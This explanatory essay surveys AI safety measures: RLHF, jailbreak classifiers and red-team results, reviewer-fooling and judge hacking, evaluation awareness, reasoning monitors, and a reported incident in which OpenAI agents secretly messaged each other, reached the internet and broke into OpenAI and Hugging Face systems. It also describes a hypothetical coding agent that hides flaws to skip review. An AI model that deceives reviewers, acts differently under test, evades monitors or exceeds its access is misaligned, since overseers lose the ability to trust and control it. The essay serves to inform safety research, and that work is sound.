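# Long-term safety measures for advanced language models and how they differ from near-term mitigations

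## What makes a safety measure near-term or long-term?

Near-term mitigations reduce harm from language models already in use, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and developers can test them on those models. Examples include training a model to refuse requests for malware and filtering out such requests before they reach the model. Long-term measures are for models more capable than today's, whenever those arrive. One is scalable oversight, a family of methods that let people or weaker models supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check on their own. Another is staged capability control, which allows a model to pass a given level of capability only with specified safeguards or a specified argument for its safety.

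### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. The strengths of those connections, called weights, hold what the model has learned. The first stage of building one is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. When it predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

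Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but is poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which two models were asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B answered George W. Bush, then rambled on about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar of 2009, much like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training after pretraining, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

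That later training is called post-training, and Lambert divides it into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it receives a reward when its answer passes a check, such as whether a math result is correct. Preference training covers everything such checks can't settle, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

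*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed the technique on Atari games and simulated robots. The aim was to teach behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula, such as a backflip. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The system inferred a reward function from those choices and trained the robot to maximise it. The backflip took about an hour of human time.

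Five years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. They worked in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used roughly 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score that predicts the ranking.
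3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to human choices. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

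$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Contractors preferred the new model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, even though the reinforcement learning run took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3. But in the third step, a reward model scores the answers in place of people. Lambert warns that optimizing too hard against this substitute makes training go wrong, so developers have to limit the optimization. The method also assumes that people can tell which of two answers is better. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, even when judging the output of a 2022 model.

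### Misuse and misalignment

Ouyang and colleagues thought that InstructGPT's greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually did what a user asked, even when the answer could lead to harm. This leaves a model open to misuse, in which people do harm by using it for dangerous ends. Misalignment is a different problem, in which a model pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and it can occur even when the user means no harm.

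*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. It distinguishes misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI system itself is the adversary. The two need different remedies, since vetting customers does nothing about a model with the wrong aims.

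RLHF can itself produce misalignment. If the people who rate answers favour those that match their own opinions, the model learns to flatter. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's verdict on an argument agreed with the user's stated opinion of it 80% of the time. They also describe a worse, hypothetical case in which a developer rewards a coding system for each change that goes live, and the system learns to get changes live instead of learning to write good code. While reviewers watch closely, it only cuts corners where they are unlikely to notice. Once they trust it and relax, it plants a flaw that lets it skip review.

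Shah and colleagues count a harmful output as misalignment only if the cause lies in the model or its training. If a model jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, that is a mistake rather than misalignment, and they leave mistakes mostly to ordinary safety engineering. They also set aside structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, with no single party at fault. The categories can overlap. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a malicious person to help smuggle its weights out of the company.

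### Four meanings of "near-term" and "long-term"

The two labels come from an older argument over which problems in AI deserve attention. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected the definitions then in use and found four different questions mixed together in them:

- **Capabilities:** does the problem come from current systems or from much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** do the effects fall now or far in the future?
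- **Certainty:** is the problem well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity:** does the work address harms of every size, or chiefly the very large?

Date and capability are both sliding scales, and some definitions use one for "near-term" and the other for "long-term". For example, Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to AI policy careers defined near-term issues by date, as those society is grappling with today, and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced.

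This confusion affected a 2016 debate about superhuman AI. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the risk is important and feasible today, which a survey about dates can't settle.

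Three examples show how much a safety measure's place can vary from one scale to another. The first is a filter that blocks questions about making weapons. The second is debate, in which two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. The third is a rule that forbids further training past a capability threshold, the level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards.

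| Measure | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons filter | Today's models | Immediate | Middling | Very high |
| Debate | Models whose answers people cannot judge alone | From the first use of such models onward | Low | Wide range, up to very high |
| Rule against training past a threshold | Models beyond the threshold | Benefits later, costs at once | Low | Very high |

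The filter is hard to classify because the harm it guards against is as extreme as any, which would make it a long-term measure if sorted by extremity, but it runs on models already on sale. Testers can also attack it now and count how often it fails. It rates only moderately on certainty because the size of the danger is in doubt. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.

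The training rule is hard to classify for a different reason. A company can adopt it today, but it governs models the company has not yet trained. Actual rules tend to be milder than an outright block on training. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, sets one threshold at the point where a model can fully automate the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Once a model reaches it, Google reviews the safeguards before releasing the model publicly or putting it to high-risk use inside the company. Further training does not have to wait for those safeguards, and the only condition on it concerns the security of the weights against theft and tampering.

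Capability is the most useful of the four scales for sorting safety measures because it largely determines what anyone can test. Developers can test a mitigation directly on an existing model, but for a model that does not exist yet they have to rely on theory or on experiments with less capable models. This indirect evidence is weaker, regardless of how soon the future model is expected.

Dates are a poor way to separate near-term from long-term measures because forecasts change. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) points out that the best-regarded forecast of 2020 put the median arrival of transformative AI three decades away, while by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years. He argues that calling something "long-term" when leading experts expect it within the decade invites confusion, and he would drop the label. Defining the term by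 capability meets most of his objection, because a shorter forecast then changes how urgent a measure is but not whether it counts as long-term.

Replacing "near-term" and "long-term" with new labels does not by itself separate timing from difficulty and capability. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), an essay on AI policy in Africa, uses the terms "proximate" and "structural" safety. Its proximate risks are near-term, fairly tractable and caused by existing systems, so the label still combines all three. Bengio and colleagues instead organise their survey around "emerging risks" at the frontier of capability, a category that includes both documented and uncertain harms.

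Sorting by capability has a drawback. Current models keep becoming more capable, so a long-term measure can become near-term without itself changing. Safeguards against help with weapons made this shift within about a year. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that, on early evidence, existing models did not meaningfully add to anyone's ability to cause severe harm. They saw such safeguards largely as preparation. By the end of that year, several companies had put them into released products.

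### One developer's plan, and the cases in between

The DeepMind plan combines both kinds of measure. It addresses severe harm, meaning events grave enough to damage humanity as a whole. For lesser risks, Shah and colleagues favour releasing a technology in stages and fixing problems as they appear, but severe harm has to be prevented in advance. They compare this to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule that out by theoretical analysis.

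Developers can try most of the measures in the misuse half of the plan on current models. They first test whether a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, they monitor its use, restrict access to vetted users, guard the weights and train the model to refuse harmful requests. A red team, a group assigned to attack the system, then tries to get past these defences. The plan gives this team advantages that outsiders lack, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than the team does.

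There are two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that has the intended aims. It relies on scalable oversight, which DeepMind calls "amplified oversight" and which should produce feedback as good as a person would give if they understood every reason behind the model's answer. Developers then look for the situations in which the model is most likely to misbehave and train it on them. The second line is designed for the case where the first has failed, and it treats the model like an untrusted employee. Developers limit what the model can access, and a monitor that needs little compute reads its output and passes suspicious cases to a more capable monitor that needs more. A red team tests these safeguards by instructing or training a model to attempt harm and seeing how far it gets.

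Shah and colleagues think it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, built from methods that can be added quickly to existing training. It is meant for systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical work. They defer work on dangers specific to superintelligence, or to models that edit their own weights, because they assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow steadily. If that holds, researchers would see new dangers coming. The assumption is reasonable given the record they survey, but steady progress can still be very fast. If AI speeds up AI research, safety research has to speed up too, and Shah and colleagues say it is hard to predict which would gain more in the longer run.

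In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) say that the plan still describes the team's overall vision, but that the team's work now focuses more on current models. The team used to prefer conceptual methods that might scale to superintelligence. It avoided the day-to-day priorities of Gemini, Google's main model, because it considered them poor analogies for future risks. It now builds its alignment work into Gemini because it thinks current models probably resemble the ones that will substantially accelerate AI research. If that view is right, the same work can serve as both a near-term mitigation and a long-term measure.

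RLHF has been both a near-term and a long-term measure from early on. Christiano and colleagues presented it partly as a step toward addressing worries about misaligned AI. Ouyang and colleagues used it to improve a commercial product and also called it a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems. They conceded that working on current models doesn't directly address problems that appear only in superhuman ones, but it gave them quick evidence about what works.

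Chain-of-thought monitoring is even harder to classify. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that text for signs of bad intent. Developers can test this now, but it mainly targets misalignment in models capable enough to do serious damage. Shah and Farquhar accept that the written reasoning is often unfaithful on easy tasks, where the model does not need it. On hard tasks the model cannot reach the answer without it, so the text should be informative. The method may also stop working as models advance, since future models could reason in an internal form that nobody can read. In that case the team expects to fall back on the plan's second line of defence.

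## What do today's mitigations do, and how well do they work?

Developers layer several mitigations because each one lets some dangerous requests through. A well-documented example is the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections that Anthropic introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company applied them as a precaution because it could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them.

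Anthropic already trained its models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under ASL-2, the previous baseline. ASL-3 adds filters, closer monitoring and better protection of the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the resulting safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question".

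A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give answers its safeguards should block. Anthropic concentrates on stopping universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the dangerous questions in a field. Making a biological weapon takes many steps over a long period, so an attacker with little training would need reliable answers to many questions. Anthropic accepts that a single well-known fact, such as the formula of a nerve agent, may get through. At launch, the new filters covered only biological weapons.

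### The layers, in the order a request meets them

The developer decides what each customer may use before any filter runs. Under ASL-3, Anthropic vets organisations for legitimacy, basic security and a record of following its rules. It then exempts those that pass from some filters but keeps monitoring them. By 2026 this had grown into separate access tiers. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Fable is open to everyone, while Mythos is only for members of trusted access programmes and has safeguards that allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

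Vetting takes staff time more than computing power, and it spares approved researchers many wrongful refusals. But a developer knows little about most of its customers. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026).

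The request then meets an input classifier, a smaller AI system that scores text as harmful or harmless. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trains its own:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks advice on purifying restricted chemicals.
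2. A model without refusal training writes large numbers of example questions and answers of both kinds.
3. Software varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known styles of attack.
4. Anthropic trains a language model on the results, together with ordinary harmless text, to tell the two kinds apart.

Staff cover a new danger by editing the list of what is permitted and forbidden and generating new examples. The permitted half matters as much as the forbidden half, because without it the classifier blocks too many harmless questions. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable Claude model.

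If the request gets past the input classifier, the model may still refuse, because developers reward refusals during reinforcement learning from human feedback and related training. This layer needs no second model, so it adds almost no computation, but it is weak against a determined attacker. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts that hired attackers had written. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, and about 14% against one with refusal training. Adding an input classifier cut the 14% to 2%, and adding an output classifier too cut it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low, probably because many of the prompts no longer asked quite the original question.

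An output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trains its classifier to predict, from each partial answer, whether the whole answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the score passes a limit. This catches requests that looked innocent until the model began to answer, but running the classifier on every token takes a lot of compute.

In the last layer, Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers over past conversations, where speed does not matter. They run too late to stop an answer, and privacy and data-retention rules limit what they can examine, but they cause no refusals and can reveal jailbreaks that the live filters missed. Anthropic removes users who persistently try to jailbreak Claude, according to Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The company also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black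 markets for jailbreaks. When one turns up, a language model generates many similar attacks, and Anthropic retrains the live classifiers on them, aiming to finish within days or weeks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to keeping all these protections at least as strong as they are now.

### Anthropic's tests of its own classifiers

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending between 3,200 and 7,400 hours in total. They had to extract answers to ten questions about weapons of mass destruction, and a grading model compared each answer with what an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of the unprotected model, and none answered more than five in full detail.

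Partial leaks may be of little use for a task with many steps. The most successful attacker got full answers to six of the ten questions across all reports. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a full answer at each step and needs one at every step, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This simplifies a calculation that Sharma and colleagues offer only as an illustration. It assumes the steps are independent, which they are not really, since anyone who finds a universal jailbreak gets nearly all the answers at once.

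The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. A second version used a smaller model and a longer list of permitted content. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of a set of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14% for refusal training alone, but the hired attackers never tested it, and its rules covered only chemical weapons. As of early 2025, neither version had been shown to be both practical to deploy and robust against the hired attackers.

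Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested robustness and cost on the same system. Their final design begins with a probe, a very simple calculation on the internal numbers that Claude produces anyway while writing. The probe checks all traffic at almost no cost and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, which judges the question and answer together. The system then combines the two scores:

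$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The system refuses if the result is too high. Anthropic can make the probe very sensitive because a false alarm only triggers a second check. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than a pair of ordinary classifiers does.

The table compares this design with three earlier ones. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

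| System | Attack attempts | Serious failures | Failures per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

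In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found a jailbreak that got the last system to answer all eight questions. The fall in cost is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because it is based on so few failures. At the first system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four failures, and one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

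### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The answers the institute extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The effort needed to get past safeguards did rise sharply. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the biological safeguards of the first and over 7 hours for the second. Progress was much slower outside biology. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies described a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. More capable models were not reliably more robust either. In data from a public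 attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much work each company puts into its defences.

Hours of expert work became a less reliable measure of a safeguard's strength in February 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute reported a fully automated attack that succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Human attackers had previously spent more than 3,700 hours on Anthropic's classifiers and completely defeated them once.

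FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures robustness in dollars instead. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. For Grok 4.5, finding one that worked in every field tested cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24.

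These prices are for an attacker with little skill, and FAR.AI deliberately held back some attacks. For some models, attackers with expertise found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The two strongest models therefore withstood a cheap, standard attack, which is an easier test than the institute's experts set. An attacker can also switch to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so one company's good defences do little to protect the public while competitors' models of similar ability remain easy to break.

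### The price in wrongful refusals

The more capable a model is, the more harm a missed attack could do, and the more harmless requests a developer may choose to block. In spring 2026 Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were good enough for its new Mythos model and let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later it released Fable 5, a public version with stronger safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

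A wider "safety margin", Anthropic's name for requests that are probably harmless but that its classifiers block anyway, helped make this possible. In cybersecurity, Anthropic wants the classifiers to block ransomware and other plainly criminal work. It also has them block penetration testing, in which security staff break into a system with its owner's permission, because a criminal could make the same request. It wants them to allow debugging and firewall setup. The classifiers block a large fraction of the low-risk work in between, such as finding flaws that other models could also find.

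Fable 5 launched with almost every biology query blocked. Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, which cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The classifier still blocked queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained of little use for professional biology or drug development. A separate programme gives verified life scientists access to other Claude models with looser biology filters.

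The average rate of false alarms doesn't show which users they affect most. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no diversion. Most of the other sessions presumably belonged to biologists and security workers. By September 2026 Anthropic had reduced false alarms in Fable 5.1, though that model's cyber safeguards still triggered more readily than those of the less capable Opus 5.

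### Why experience can judge these measures

Developers can describe the harm they want to prevent well enough to write rules and test questions for it, and then hire people to try to cause it. Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000 in total to people who tried to get past their classifiers. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the classifiers. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software error in the test system. Time reported that a later bounty programme produced a real one. Anthropic fixed the weakness and paid the finder $25,000.

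Government testers can probe models more thoroughly than ordinary attackers because companies give them inside access. In 2025 OpenAI let the UK institute use models without guardrails and unreleased versions of its safeguards, according to CyberScoop. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two new flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

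Repairs can take longer and have side effects. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed the restrictions on foreign nationals because Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Access returned on July 1, less than three weeks after the suspension, but the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

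Anthropic maintains that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, since several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It responded similarly to a separate public claim that someone had jailbroken Fable 5, saying that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and the others contained only public information, Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. Anthropic was judging its own product in both cases, and the industry has no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed a scale from 0 to 4 based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. On this scale, a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell software flaw would have rated as serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, and would rate zero now that every scanner can.

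Patching protects best against slow harms. Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs help repeatedly, so fixing a vulnerability after a few days may still stop them, whereas a cyberattack can do its damage before the patch arrives. The tests measure only how often a model gives forbidden answers, and the UK AI Security Institute cautions that such an answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

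### Models with downloadable weights

Most of these measures work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the classifiers, and the developer cannot ban users' accounts or patch copies that people have already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques remove refusal training cheaply, and it got past the safeguards of open-weight models far faster than those of well-defended closed ones.

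Theft would expose a closed model in the same way, so half of ASL-3 concerns protecting the weights. Anthropic requires two people to authorise certain actions, restricts what software staff can run and limits how quickly data can leave its systems. These measures are meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers.

Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, which is one safeguard that could still work after the model is published. The institute has seen early evidence that this can work without harming the model's other abilities, but considers the method's precision and effectiveness unproven.

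In late 2025 the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The cost of building a model with any given ability has also fallen quickly, so dangerous abilities are likely to spread to models without working safeguards. The institute therefore sees strong safeguards on the leading models mainly as a way to give defenders time to use new abilities first and governments time to prepare.

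## Why might today's mitigations fail on more capable models?

Anthropic could build and test its weapons classifiers because its staff knew which answers they wanted to block. Bad answers become harder to identify as models take on more difficult work. Few people can check a long proof or a large program well, and training on human judgments rewards flaws that reviewers miss. Tests become less useful if a model can tell them from real use. Monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on that text being readable and accurately reflecting how the model reached its answer. Researchers have already observed early forms of all these problems, but any estimate of how much worse they will get as models improve is an extrapolation.

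### Errors that reviewers miss

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer approves every answer in which they find no error. A reviewer who catches 90% of the wrong answers misses 2, and one who catches 30% misses 14. If both approve all 80 correct answers, the first reports 82 good answers and the second reports 94, so the worse reviewer makes the model look better.

Training then makes approved answers more likely, including the 14 wrong ones, and makes the errors that the reviewer caught rarer, so the errors that remain are the kind this reviewer cannot see. In the extreme case, all 20 mistakes are of this kind, and approval reaches 100% while accuracy is still 80%.

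Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives a formula for the gap between approval and accuracy. If *a* is the model's accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that pass and *m* the share of correct answers that the reviewer rejects, then

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - a\,m$$

For the second reviewer, the gap is 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.8 × 0 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points. It cannot exceed 1 − *a*, the share of answers that are wrong. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that the model often gets wrong and the reviewer cannot check.

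Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this effect with human reviewers. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs, and paid 45 reviewers to judge output from before and after reinforcement learning. Reviewers had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Training raised approval of the programs by 14.3 percentage points and approval of the answers by 6 to 9 points, but correctness barely improved. Reviewers approved 48% of faulty programs, up from 30%. In one version of the question task, they approved 70% of wrong answers, up from 47%. The models had learned to make up supporting evidence and to write faulty code that passed the simple tests reviewers ran.

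The size of that effect is now in doubt. The ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes serious faults in the code. The software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer held enough information to answer the question, and the reward model never saw the passage. When a model cannot find the right answer and its grader cannot recognise it, training can teach the model little except how to sound convincing. When the critics re-ran one version of the question task with a newer model and full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the effect disappeared. They did not repeat the human study or re-run the programming task. They accept the general mechanism and point out that it has already occurred in products trained on users' feedback.

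Later experiments replaced the human reviewers with AI judges and included control runs that rewarded correct answers. Zhou had a small model solve grade-school math problems, judge its own solutions and learn from the verdicts. To keep accuracy low, Zhou stopped the model from working through the problems step by step. The share of its own solutions that the model approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. A panel of three judges from different model families still approved 55% of the wrong answers, even though approval had to be unanimous. When the model could work step by step and got 84% of problems right, the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 points.

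In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) varied the quality of the judge. The table shows what happened to a model with 1.5 billion weights after 150 steps of training on similar problems. The judges come from the same family as the model.

| Source of the reward | Answers approved, before → after | Answers correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion weights | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
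| Judge with 3 billion weights | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Judge with 7 billion weights | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Answer key | – | 61% → 65% |

A better judge prevented the fall in accuracy, but approval still rose while correctness did not improve. Late in training, the largest judge approved 54% of the model's wrong answers, up from 22%. One of these answers was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

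These experiments demonstrate the mechanism in small models on easy math, but they are much weaker evidence about an evaluator supervising a model more capable than itself. All but one of Wang's judges were at least as large as the model they judged, and the exception was about as good at the problems as that model. Zhou also found that a judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before using the model's, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the answer while checking. But this remedy works only when the judge can solve the problem itself, and scalable oversight is meant for cases where it cannot.

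### Tests that models recognise

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, matters most when developers want to know how a model behaves if nobody is checking. A model that detects a test might behave better than it otherwise would, or hide an ability by underperforming. It might also behave worse, because it treats the situation as a simulation with no real consequences.

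Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use for *EvalDetectBench*. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation served a practical task or an assessment, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. Their main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1.

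The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found a best result of 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent. They used different transcripts, so the two sets of figures do not form a trend. But the improvement within each family suggests that the ability grows with general capability.

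Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound because they asked the models directly whether they were being tested, and a model may never consider this unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Even a model that scores 0.89 misranks about one in nine pairs of a test and a real interaction. If it meant to misbehave only in real use, it would sometimes mistake a test for real use and get caught, but this would happen less often as the score rises.

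It is less clear that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites conflicting experiments in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning to add or remove the thought that it was in a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that this changed how often models took covert actions, but Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. The results may conflict partly because evaluation awareness is not a single capability. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring it in open models and found that the results were barely correlated, though recognising a test did have a measurable effect on safety behaviour.

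*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. In an essay on measuring progress in pretraining, OpenAI expects further gains to make models more aware of both tests and training, and to make the main forms of alignment auditing less reliable. This is a forecast, but OpenAI has access to models it has not released.

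### Reasoning that monitors can read

Developers can look for evaluation awareness by reading what a model writes before it answers. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. They also cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, an evaluation group, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Models that write no reasoning mentioned being tested in under 1% of runs, but their behavior did not clearly suggest that they were unaware of it.

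So a model may be aware that it is being tested even if it doesn't mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* gives another example, using a model that other researchers had trained to behave differently during tests. That model adds type hints, which are notes on the kind of data a program handles, only when it believes it is being tested. It sometimes added them without writing anything about being tested, so a monitor that searched its reasoning for the word "test" would have missed those cases.

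The experiments by Knecht and colleagues raise another doubt about faithfulness. If deleting a thought barely changes the answer, that thought probably did not produce the answer. This doubt is weaker for hard tasks, for the reason Shah and Farquhar give. A complete loss of legibility is still hypothetical, but OpenAI takes it seriously enough to propose that developers agree to limit capability gains until they reach a concrete monitoring milestone, such as a successor to today's reasoning monitors.

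### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, copies that use tools and work through a task over many steps. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

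OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Redwood Research, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

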